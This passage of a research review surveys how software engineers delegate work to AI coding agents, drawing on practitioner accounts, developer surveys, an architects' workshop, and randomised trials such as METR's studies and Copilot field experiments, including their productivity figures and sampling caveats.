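It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It* reports that in October 2024 Torvalds called the AI industry "90 percent marketing and 10 percent reality". In a July 2026 message that Willison reproduces, Torvalds told Linux developers that AI was clearly useful, but that this might not have been so clear a year earlier.

Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December, according to The Decoder (2026). In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", a remark that Willison also quotes. In *November Inflection*, Martin Fowler (2026) links the shift to new models, above all Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and to the Christmas holidays, when busy people had time to try them. He quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing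 code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades.

In March 2026 Karpathy put an agent to work on nanochat, the program that agents had been so little help with. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. According to Latent Space, these cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. But both the model and the task had changed since October. Each experiment in March produced a number that could be used to judge it, whereas the code in October had to fit Karpathy's own idea of a clean, simple program, which only he could judge.

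Denicola's account is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because he went back to the same codebase about a year later. The first time, agents got stuck on sorting file names. In early 2026, he used Claude Code to replace the whole part of jsdom that loads scripts, images and other files, where he had been meaning to fix a bug since 2019. The first version took five days and a second, more thorough one took eight. He checked every line and kept asking for simpler solutions, and the result closed five difficult bug reports.

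During the METR trial, he felt faster working with AI, but developers in the trial took 19% longer on average when they could use it. His own times don't show whether AI sped him up or slowed him down. One batch of tests took him 4 hours 20 minutes with AI, against an estimate of one hour, but he also misjudged how long tasks would take without AI, sometimes guessing too high and sometimes too low. He now thinks that agents are "probably a speedup" for experienced developers on large codebases.

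He is more certain that the new models haven't changed the need to plan and set priorities. The oldest bug he fixed had been open since 2016, and only six people had ever voted for it. Agents made the work so absorbing, he writes, that an undisciplined team could write beautiful code and fix every minor bug, yet finish no earlier than before.

### Work that nobody else would have done

Most of the work in these accounts had never been done by junior engineers, so it added to the amount of software without taking work from anyone. Nobody would have hired a junior to draw sound waves for Torvalds's hobby project. Denicola's bugs had gone unfixed for years. Sanfilippo had always wanted a test system for one of his side projects but could never justify the time until he used an agent to build it.

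Hashimoto's routine in early 2026 comes closer to substituting agents for junior engineers. In the last half hour of the day, he had agents sort through Ghostty's bug reports. The next morning he picked out the ones an agent would almost certainly solve, which he calls "slam dunks", and let an agent work through them one at a time while he did something more interesting. A senior engineer in a company might have given small bugs to juniors in much the same way.

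He also says he is deeply worried about skills, particularly among juniors who don't have a firm grasp of the fundamentals. Sanfilippo has a similar doubt about young programmers who can't yet form a mental picture of how a program works. He doesn't think they will learn this by reviewing an agent's code for a customer's website. He suggests they would do better to write a small database or a small interpreter (a program that runs other programs) themselves.

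## Interviews and surveys of software engineers

Hashimoto, Sanfilippo and the others could describe exactly what an agent did on a particular afternoon. Interviews and surveys lose most of that detail, but they can show whether less famous engineers divide their work in the same way. They mostly do, handing over small, well-specified jobs and keeping the decisions for themselves. They disagree about design, and their estimates of how much they gain are less trustworthy than their descriptions of what they delegate.

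### What 99 developers said about agents

The most detailed list of tasks comes from Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. The title refers to "vibe coding", Karpathy's term for trusting the agent so completely that you forget the code exists. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers use coding agents for 45 minutes each, interviewed each of them for another 30 minutes, and surveyed 99 others. The developers they watched used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so the study predates the models that changed Karpathy's habits at the end of that year.

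All the participants had at least three years of professional experience, and those in the survey averaged almost thirteen. The researchers recruited the survey group by emailing 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub. Only 6% replied, and the sample leans towards enthusiasts, as the researchers intended. Enthusiasts probably overrate agents, so the tasks they keep for themselves are the more informative results.

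The researchers asked survey respondents what the agent had done well and badly on their latest task, and which kinds of work they preferred to do with and without agents. The researchers then sorted the written answers by type of task and counted how many respondents described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each type.

| Type of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
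| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Boilerplate and scaffolding | 25 | 0 |
| Documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| General refactoring | 18 | 3 |
| Back-end work | 14 | 1 |
| Front-end work in general | 10 | 3 |
| Screen layout and styling | 9 | 4 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level plans, such as architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Producing code that needs no checks or changes | 5 | 23 |
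| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

(Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. Business logic is the set of rules particular to an organisation, such as who gets a refund.)

Respondents answered in their own words rather than choosing tasks from a list, so the 74 who didn't mention boilerplate may well agree with the 25 who praised agents for it. The differences between rows are still large enough to be meaningful, and the top rows closely resemble what experienced engineers usually say about routine work.

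Interface work is the standard example of what assistants do well, but it got a more mixed reception than documentation, tests or back-end work. One respondent was happy with the Apple screens an agent had built, while another said that little things in the interface were wrong and took a long time to fix. One of the observed developers had asked about thirty times for an animated web banner without getting the result they wanted. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents can build a screen but are poor at controlling its exact appearance. A person can see at a glance that a banner looks wrong, but then has to explain the problem in words.

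The complaints about existing code may matter more to engineers in companies, where most work starts from code that somebody else wrote. One respondent's agent kept writing its own versions of functions that core libraries already provided. Karpathy had the opposite problem when agents brought back a standard component he had deliberately replaced. In both cases, the new code didn't fit the existing code. Agents sometimes handle existing code well, though. One of the observed developers had moved a program to React, a popular library for building web interfaces, with an agent in three days instead of an estimated two weeks, and hadn't found a bug in it since. The researchers guess that this worked because React is so common and the old code served as a guide.

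Respondents' views on using agents for architecture depended partly on whether they were discussing a design with the agent or letting it choose one. All six respondents who talked problems through with an agent found this useful, and 11 liked agents for brainstorming, while 5 didn't. One kept high-level planning away from agents but still discussed it with them to avoid blind spots. Most objections were to letting the agent choose.

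The count of 0 to 12 for replacing human decisions is weaker evidence about what agents can do than it looks, because people may prefer to do something themselves for reasons other than the agents' ability. One respondent checks everything an agent produces because they are responsible for the code, and would presumably keep checking even if the agent rarely made mistakes. The count of 2 to 15 for business logic seems closer to a real limit of the tools, since respondents attributed it to how much context such work needs.

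### How they supervise

Eleven of the 13 observed developers were building or planning something new, and all eleven controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one had the agent polish a plan that people had written. Two of the plans had more than 70 steps, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Across the group, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt.

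One developer's prompt to a coding agent already contained much of the design for a feature that would let users score notes on a document from 1 to 4. The developer described how the scores should look and where the program should save them, named the file that handles the keyboard, and divided the job into three steps: change the data format, add the keys, and draw the scores on the screen. The developer told the agent to do only the first step.

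How closely people read the agent's code depended on how well they knew the area. Nine of the 13 were working on something familiar, and they carefully reviewed every change. Three were working in an unfamiliar area. They let the agent lead and didn't necessarily read its code, but they watched what the program did and refused some of the packages the agent tried to install. The other one wrote his own code and used the agent to explain the system to him. Years of experience don't explain the difference, because the nine included people with three years and one with twenty-five.

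The survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time, and half of them mentioned setting the requirements and the design themselves. None said agents were suitable for working completely alone. They still enjoyed working with agents, giving an average rating of 5.1 out of 6 when comparing it with programming without them.

The Adaptavist Group's press release *83% of developers are vibe coding* (June 2026) seems to contradict the study's title. In its survey of 240 professional developers in the US and UK, 83% vibe code "in some form". Some habits may have changed in eight months, but people also use the term much more loosely now. Even in the 2025 study, one respondent thought vibe coding was fine for a prototype of about 2,000 lines.

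### What architects hand over

Architects spend their time on the kind of work that the 99 developers were reluctant to delegate. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a 90-minute discussion of this work among 22 people at a software design conference in Germany in July 2026. Of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire, 12 were academics and five rated themselves as proficient or expert architects. The 18 respondents had a median of 14 years in software development but 5 in architecture. Their views are informed but don't represent those of working architects in general.

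The least controversial use was keeping architecture decision records, short files stating what a team decided and why. Participants also used these records as memory for agents, which start each session without remembering the last one. In the online shop, an agent could learn from such a record why the earlier database split failed, if someone had written down the real reason.

Participants also used AI to work out the structure of old systems from their code, build prototypes, compare alternatives, and look for security threats with a standard checklist. One described asking Claude about moving a component into its own service. Claude's response supported the move, and after a few exchanges Claude had made the change.

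Some participants found that agents do badly in an empty project. One writes the first one or two features by hand so that the agent has something to imitate. The developers surveyed in 2025, however, had complained about existing code. The two experiences are compatible if a small amount of consistent code helps an agent and a large amount of inconsistent code hinders it.

The group broadly agreed that people, not AI, should decide how to divide the system and its responsibilities, and should answer for the result. They also thought people should write the rules that everyone follows, such as which technologies a company allows. One participant's company keeps such rules in a document that governs both staff and agents, and only people may edit it. The group's reasons were partly that an AI lacks information about a team's skills or the company's strategy, and partly that a person should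 be responsible. One participant, speaking as a lawyer, wanted a human "who I can punish".

For everything else, the group decided how much to check based on what they called criticality, which combines uncertainty with the effort of changing something later. Some would accept a proposal they didn't fully understand if a mistake would do little damage. Criticality is different from difficulty. A better model may reduce the uncertainty, but it does much less to reduce the effort of undoing a bad database split once customers depend on it.

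The participants disagreed on whether to avoid using AI for some tasks. Some did so because they feared losing the skill or because they liked the work. Others saw no point in doing work a machine can do. They also disagreed on whether architects need to understand every decision, and whether code still has to be easy to maintain if an AI can rewrite the whole system.

Another worry was that architects who accept a quick, adequate answer miss better ones. An architect who hasn't studied a problem closely doesn't know what else was possible and, as one participant put it, ends up with a proper solution but not a brilliant one. The group called the related problem of gradually losing track of how one's own system works cognitive debt. Van Heesch and colleagues add that frequent requests for approval make this worse, because people start to click them away like cookie banners. If they are right,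 having a person make the final decision is a safeguard only while that person still understands the system.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much they gain from delegating work to AI. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students. Another 87 were software engineers, 71 were researchers, and 48 had founded or managed a company or team. The survey measured both speed gain, which is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value gain, which is how much more useful work a person produces overall. Respondents reported a median speed gain of 3 times and a median value gain of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

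The gap arises because people take on different work when AI makes some tasks faster. Suppose a researcher works 36 hours of a 40-hour week without AI and spends the other four building a small website with an agent. Without AI, the website would have taken thirty times as long, or 120 hours, and the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours. The speed gain is therefore 156/40 = 3.9 (METR's own illustration). But the researcher would never have spent three weeks on that website, which may be worth almost nothing to the project. Denicola made a similar point about fixing old bugs that hardly anyone had voted for.

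The example also shows that "how much faster are you?" has two meanings. AI made no difference to the researcher's speed on the tasks they would have done anyway, but the answer is 3.9 if the question refers to the tasks they now do. METR guesses that staff answering Anthropic's internal surveys have the second meaning in mind and therefore give estimates that are too high. Several of those surveys were also small, with fewer than 20 people each for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

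METR asked about value gain in three ways. It asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of them, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. The answers to the first and third questions should be roughly reciprocal, because someone who would need two months for a month's work would produce about half as much in one. But there was a considerable discrepancy, so respondents can't have had a firm number in mind.

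There are other reasons for caution, most of which METR gives itself. The researchers used a convenience sample of people they could reach through GitHub, university directories, social media and their own contacts. Only about 2% of those they emailed replied. Software engineers made up a quarter of the sample, so the medians aren't specific to them. METR's staff reported lower value gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew that developers in METR's early-2025 experiment had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

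METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had public results of their work, and METR was confident that both were exaggerating. Two others gave descriptions that didn't match what METR believed agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of work more than its value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

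The median participant also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which fits a belief in large gains. METR calls this weak evidence, partly because Claude estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location.

### Use by task and by experience

Larger surveys show which tasks people use AI for, but in less detail. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, although fewer than half of the respondents answered the AI questions. According to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), 69% of respondents used AI to write code in areas they knew, 64% to debug or refactor, 59% for simple technical questions, 58% to write or improve tests, and 50% to understand an unfamiliar codebase. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives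 slightly lower figures for the first two, 67% and 61%. Only 20% used AI to deploy, run or repair live systems.

The high figure for familiar code is consistent with Torvalds and Karpathy delegating what they knew least. Most engineers spend most of their time on familiar code, so writing it can be the most common use of AI even if they delegate a larger share of their unfamiliar work.

Ardan Labs reports that about 75% of respondents rated AI useful or very useful for implementation, and 73% for debugging and refactoring. Only 35% gave it those ratings for communication, and 46% neither used AI for communication nor planned to. Communication also took up more of the working week than any other activity for the Microsoft developers surveyed in 2024. If that is typical, a big part of the job has changed much less than coding has.

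The survey also asked how far people trusted AI output at work, and the answers fit the idea that verification is what matters:

| Answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

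Stack Overflow says trust in AI has risen hugely, from 31% in 2025 to more than 87%. The 87% figure includes everyone who trusts AI under some condition, however narrow, so it is a poor measure of how much opinion has changed.

Less experienced developers seem to rely on AI more. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a blog post on a survey of web developers, reports that those with fewer years of experience let AI write more of their code. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that early-career and mid-career developers may turn to AI first when learning, while experienced developers still start with technical documentation.

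In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey on agents, however, 52% of architects used agents every day, compared with 40% of developers. Architects were also more worried than most respondents about accuracy and security. They may be using agents mainly for tasks such as documentation and prototypes, as the architects in Germany did, and they could do so every day without trusting an agent to design anything.

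The biggest survey isn't necessarily the most representative. Our World in Data points out that people who visit Stack Overflow often are more likely to see its survey. Answers also depend on the question. In SlashData's *AI in the Developer Workflow*, code generation was the most common use of AI assistants, but only 49% of developers who used them reported it.

Most surveys don't distinguish someone who once asked AI for a test from someone who delegates every test to it. In *Survey Questions*, DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, asks people to rate how much they have relied on AI for each task in the last three months, from "not at all" to "a great deal". DORA's Nathen Harvey sums up its research by calling AI an amplifier that makes good organisations better and magnifies the problems of bad ones. That might help explain why engineers with the same tool and experience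 give such different reports.

### Why people overstate their gains

To say how much time AI saved, an engineer has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. People are bad at this, and their answers conflict even on whether the benefit is growing or shrinking. METR's respondents put their value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. But in surveys by Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

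The tools clearly didn't get worse in that time. One difference is that METR asked people in 2026 to remember 2025, while Atlassian surveyed developers in each year. Developers who were impressed by a new tool may have overestimated how much time they saved in 2025. By 2026 they may have started to count the time spent correcting AI output, or forgotten how long things used to take. Forgetting this would make the 2026 figure too low, so self-reports can also understate gains.

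Pressure from employers adds another distortion. In an Adaptavist survey of 1,000 developers, 52% said they used AI more than they needed to because their company expected it (Sugue, *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, 2026). Some 47% said employers judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 37% feared losing their job if they didn't use it. Developers under this pressure have a reason to report gains from AI, at least if they doubt that their answers will stay anonymous.

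Woollacott (2026), in *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’*, reports developers' concerns from what appears to be the same survey for the technology site ITPro. Nearly half of the developers thought AI was making software a less attractive career, and three in ten said it was already harming their progress. They complained of a "verification tax", too few chances to learn by doing, and a squeeze on mid-career engineers. This is the group that a very capable agent would threaten under Ide and Talamàs's theory, but these worries don't show that anyone has lost work.

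It is much easier for engineers to remember which tasks they gave an AI agent, such as tests, than to estimate how much they gained. Surveys are therefore useful for listing delegated tasks, even when their productivity estimates are unreliable. METR adds that surveys are cheap and broad, and that their weaknesses differ from those of experiments and benchmarks. But if half of developers use AI more than they need to, some tasks will be on the list because managers wanted to see AI used, not because it helped.

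### Between 2025 and 2026

Engineers seem to have handed larger jobs to AI as the tools improved, although comparing 2025 with 2026 means comparing different people and differently worded questions. In autumn 2025, one of Huang and colleagues' respondents said that new models could manage larger tasks, which had needed breaking into small pieces a few months earlier. In the survey of web developers, the average share of code that AI generated doubled from 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. The survey had 7,258 respondents in 2026, and its makers warn that people who already use AI are probably more likely to answer (reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*).

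Worries about agents have also eased. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using them fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in April 2026. For security, the share fell from 56% to 44%. The Decoder reported that only 14% of developers in the 2025 survey used agents daily.

Engineers have also started using AI for some harder work. In 2025, respondents who mentioned complex refactoring or improving a system's architecture were mostly negative (1 positive to 4 negative), and opinions on using agents to understand an existing architecture were divided (6 to 7). By July 2026, the architects in Germany were using AI to analyse old systems, and one had let it carry out a change to the architecture. These are a few people's experiences, but they agree with that of Denicola, who rebuilt a large part of jsdom with an agent in early 2026.

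There is much less sign of change where a mistake would do serious damage. According to *Stack Overflow survey 2025 developers trust AI tools less*, 76% of developers in 2025 had no plans to use AI for deployment and monitoring, so at most 24% were using it or open to doing so. The 20% who used AI on live systems in 2026 could be a modest rise from the year before, or no rise at all. The architects still made the final decisions themselves in July 2026. Engineers now let agents build larger things, but they still mostly decide for themselves what to build and when to release it.

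## Controlled experiments with developers

A randomised trial measures how long the same work would have taken without AI, which an engineer answering a survey can only guess. Researchers randomly choose which engineers may use AI, or which tasks they may use it on, and compare the results. With enough people or tasks, the two groups should be similar apart from whether AI was allowed.

### Completion tools, 2022 to 2024

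In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write an HTTP server, the program that sends web pages to browsers, as quickly as possible. Borg and colleagues report that the 95 participants were freelancers and that those with GitHub Copilot, then a completion tool, finished 55.8% faster on average. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, found that this two-hour exercise produced the productivity figure its sources repeated most often.

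Writing an HTTP server is a very routine programming task. Participants could see the automatic tests their program had to pass, and public code contains many such servers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that the task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the models' training data.

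According to Borg and colleagues, Google ran an experiment in 2024 in which 96 of its engineers wrote a realistic piece of C++. Google randomly chose which of them could use AI for code completion, chat and adapting pasted code. Those with AI were 21% faster on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the engineers' proficiency and familiarity with the task.

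Senior engineers gained more than juniors at Google, and *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity* adds that people who spent more hours a day on code also gained more. In a six-week trial at ANZ Bank, which Borg and colleagues also describe, about 100 people solved short Python exercises 42.3% faster with Copilot, but the least proficient benefited most. The tasks may explain the difference, since an experienced engineer has more to notice and correct in a realistic task in a company's own codebase than in a short exercise.

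*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three experiments on developers doing their ordinary jobs, which companies had run to decide whether to adopt Copilot. Microsoft's began with 1,746 developers in September 2022, and Accenture's with 320 in Southeast Asia in July 2023. An unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer gave 3,054 developers access to Copilot in random order in the autumn of 2023.

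The researchers counted pull requests, which are finished changes a developer submits for review. In the combined analysis of 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests per week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%.

That is a wide range for so many people, partly because few of them used the tool at first. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers offered Copilot signed up within two weeks. The share reached 42.5% after two reminders in February 2023, but by April the control group wanted Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the experiment early. Because only some developers accepted the offer, the researchers had to scale up the difference between the groups to estimate the gain per user, which also scaled up the error. For example, if an offer raises average output by 10% and only 40% of people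 accept it, each user must have gained about 25%.

The field and 2023 results measure different things, although *Vibe Coding* describes the field result as roughly half the size of the 2023 one. The 2023 result is a 55.8% cut in the time for one task, which means working 1/0.442 = 2.26 times as fast. The field result counts pull requests, which reflect a whole week's output. If coding takes 30% of the week, as in the earlier example, the same saving leaves 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.442 = 0.83 of the original time, and output rises by about 20%. The laboratory and field results could therefore both be right.

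At Microsoft, the only company for which the researchers had hiring dates and job levels, less experienced developers were more likely to use Copilot and gained more from it. *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity* puts the gain at 27% to 39% for developers with short tenure and 8% to 13% for those with long tenure. Tenure means time at Microsoft, so the difference may partly reflect familiarity with the company's code rather than general experience. Cui and colleagues also found signs of larger gains in junior roles, which suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation.

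Becker and colleagues point out that pull request counts can overstate productivity gains, because a developer with AI might split the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues reply that each organisation has fairly stable habits about how large a pull request should be. Neither group can show how much splitting occurred.

### METR's first trial

Becker and colleagues at METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The sixteen participants, including Denicola, were experienced developers working on large open-source projects they already contributed to. On average, they had five years' experience with their project, which was ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code.

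Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting anything likely to take more than two hours. For every task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any tool or none. Developers usually recorded their screens, submitted the finished code for review as they normally would, and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on changes the reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

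Most of the work took place in February and March 2025. Developers mainly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed and its chat on 48%, so the trial covers early agents as well as chat.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F,

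where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI. Including F allows for some tasks being harder than others. The percentage change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. A β of about 0.17 gives the result, which was that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer.

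The correction for difficulty matters because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. Their average forecast time without AI was 116 minutes, against 106 for the other tasks. Comparing only average completion times would have shown a slowdown of 34%.

The researchers also checked several more mundane explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions were still 24% slower with AI, so having to learn Cursor doesn't explain the result. Measuring time from the recordings instead of the developers' own reports made almost no difference. Developers used AI in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was banned. But the sample was just sixteen people, about three quarters of whom were slower with AI.

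### Familiarity, size and unwritten context

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the developers knew the work too well to need much help. For the later tasks, developers rated beforehand their experience with that type of work and how much they would need to look things up. AI slowed them down more on the types of task they knew best and on those they could do from memory. The researchers call this evidence moderate because they had ratings for only about half the tasks and the subgroups were small.

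The developers' comments fit this pattern. One was using Git hooks for the first time and thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Git hooks are scripts that run automatically at points such as saving a change to a project's history. Another developer said that an agent had no chance of outperforming the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. Torvalds and Karpathy also delegated the work they knew least about.

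These ratings are about types of task, though, and all sixteen developers knew their codebase well. The trial therefore couldn't show whether equally experienced developers new to those projects would have gained from AI, although Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains in unfamiliar code. It also included no junior engineers, so it couldn't separate the effect of general experience from that of familiarity with the code.

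The evidence on codebase size is weaker. Developers said AI did worse in large, complex code, and one described a reorganisation in which it "introduced as many errors as it fixed". The earlier trials that found gains mostly used small new programs. But METR's trial had no small projects for comparison, and large projects also tend to be old and have high quality standards and many unwritten rules, so the effect of size is hard to isolate.

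The third explanation is that the AI lacked context nobody had written down. One developer said it didn't know that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an odd case, and that this was very hard to explain to it. Another compared it to a new contributor who makes changes in the wrong place. In the online shop, the outside newsletter company was also unwritten context. But nobody in the trial repeated tasks with and without written notes, so the trial can't show how much of the 19% such gaps explain.

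The developers also spent time on code they couldn't use. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an attempt he then threw away. Three quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the recordings, when AI was allowed, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and instead wrote prompts, waited for answers (about 4% of their time) and reviewed or cleaned up the output (about 9%).

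High standards probably made this worse. The researchers had agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt tasks from some of the same projects without human help. The agents often got the core functionality right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A startup might accept such code, but the maintainers of a mature open-source project would send it back.

It is unclear whether more practice with the tools would have helped. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the others. The one developer originally recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, corrected his figure to more than 100 hours. Including him changes the estimate for this group from 25% faster to about no difference.

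### What the developers believed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the measured effect was a 19% increase. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

This mistaken belief was one of the five likely causes of the slowdown. The developers were free to ignore the AI whenever it didn't help, so if they had known when it was slowing them down, they should have been no slower than without it. But not everyone was aiming purely for speed. Some said the work took less effort with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. An engineer may have good reason to prefer work that is slower but less tiring, even if they misjudge how long it takes.

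The developers were better at comparing tasks. Those they expected to take longest generally did, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the less they expected it to save, the more it slowed them. They seem to have known roughly where AI would be most useful but to have greatly overestimated how much it would help.

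### The tasks missing from METR's second trial

METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025, when more developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Some of these projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the results suggest that AI saved time but don't establish it. The interval for returning developers also overlaps slightly with the first trial's, which ran from 2% to 39% more time.

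METR thinks the real gain was probably larger than measured, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

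Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 120 minutes by hand. With AI, six of them take 114 minutes and the other four only 30. The measured saving then depends on which tasks the developer submits:

| Tasks submitted | Average without AI | Average with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 120 min | 80.4 min | −33% |
| Eight, with two quick ones held back | 120 min | 93 min | −22.5% |
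| Only the six slow ones | 120 min | 114 min | −5% |

Flipping a coin for each submitted task still gives a fair estimate for those tasks, but it can't correct for tasks the developer doesn't submit. The results would look like those in the bottom row whether the developer held back four tasks or never had them.

Holding back tasks makes AI look less useful in the trial, but some of the missing tasks may not have been worth much. A developer might never do a job that would take twenty hours without AI. Counting all twenty hours as saved would then overstate the benefit, as with the researcher's website in METR's survey, where a large speed gain came with little extra value. Some developers also told METR that they had started choosing different work because agents were good at it.

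Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to give up on the longest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people even less willing to do tedious work by hand.

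*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to look for differences between tasks. AI reduced task time by 6% across all developers. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest reduction for any one developer was 25%.

These differences fit METR's explanation, since AI seems to help more on the kind of task that developers held back. But TFD tried several cut-offs and chose one that made the difference between tasks larger, and it gives no margins of error. AI can save an hour only on fairly long tasks, so task length may also explain some of the difference.

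As a rough check, TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This raised the estimated time saving to 20%. These assumptions favour large gains, and TFD doesn't present the figure as a best guess. Still, 20% is far below the 67% saving implied by the median threefold speed gain in METR's 2026 survey, though that gain probably includes tasks that people would never have done without AI.

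METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The trial also began before the stronger models of late 2025, so it provides little evidence about the agents engineers were using by the end of 2026.

### Trials with agents in 2026

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) compared work with and without a coding agent on six types of task at a German company that programs industrial robots. The four engineers had between 7 and 14 years of experience with the software they used. On the first day, each worked on some tasks with the agent and on others without it. Eight weeks later, the three who returned switched, so that they tried each type of task both ways. The head of the team chose the tasks from the company's real projects.

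| Type of task | Time limit | Finished without agent | Finished with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and adapt existing code | 60 min | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Write documentation | 30 min | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Find eight planted errors | 30 min | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Reverse a robot's path | 30 min | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Write paths between many positions | 45 min | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Stack batteries | 45 min | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

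The agent was roughly as good as working by hand only for writing many nearly identical paths. Everyone who used it to copy and adapt existing code ran out of time, while those who didn't use it took between 18 and 42 minutes. This is one of the company's most common jobs, and it also sounds like ideal work for an agent. The team head rated all three agent-assisted solutions as failing to do what the task required, although he knew which ones they were.

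The tools were a major reason for this. Customer data had to stay on the company's server, so the agent, Claude Code, ran on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model far weaker than the best models of 2026. The engineers write in RAPID, a robot maker's own programming language with few public examples, and they check their work by watching a simulation that the agent had no access to. The task was routine for the engineers, but it lacked the public examples and automatic tests that make other routine work easy for a language model.

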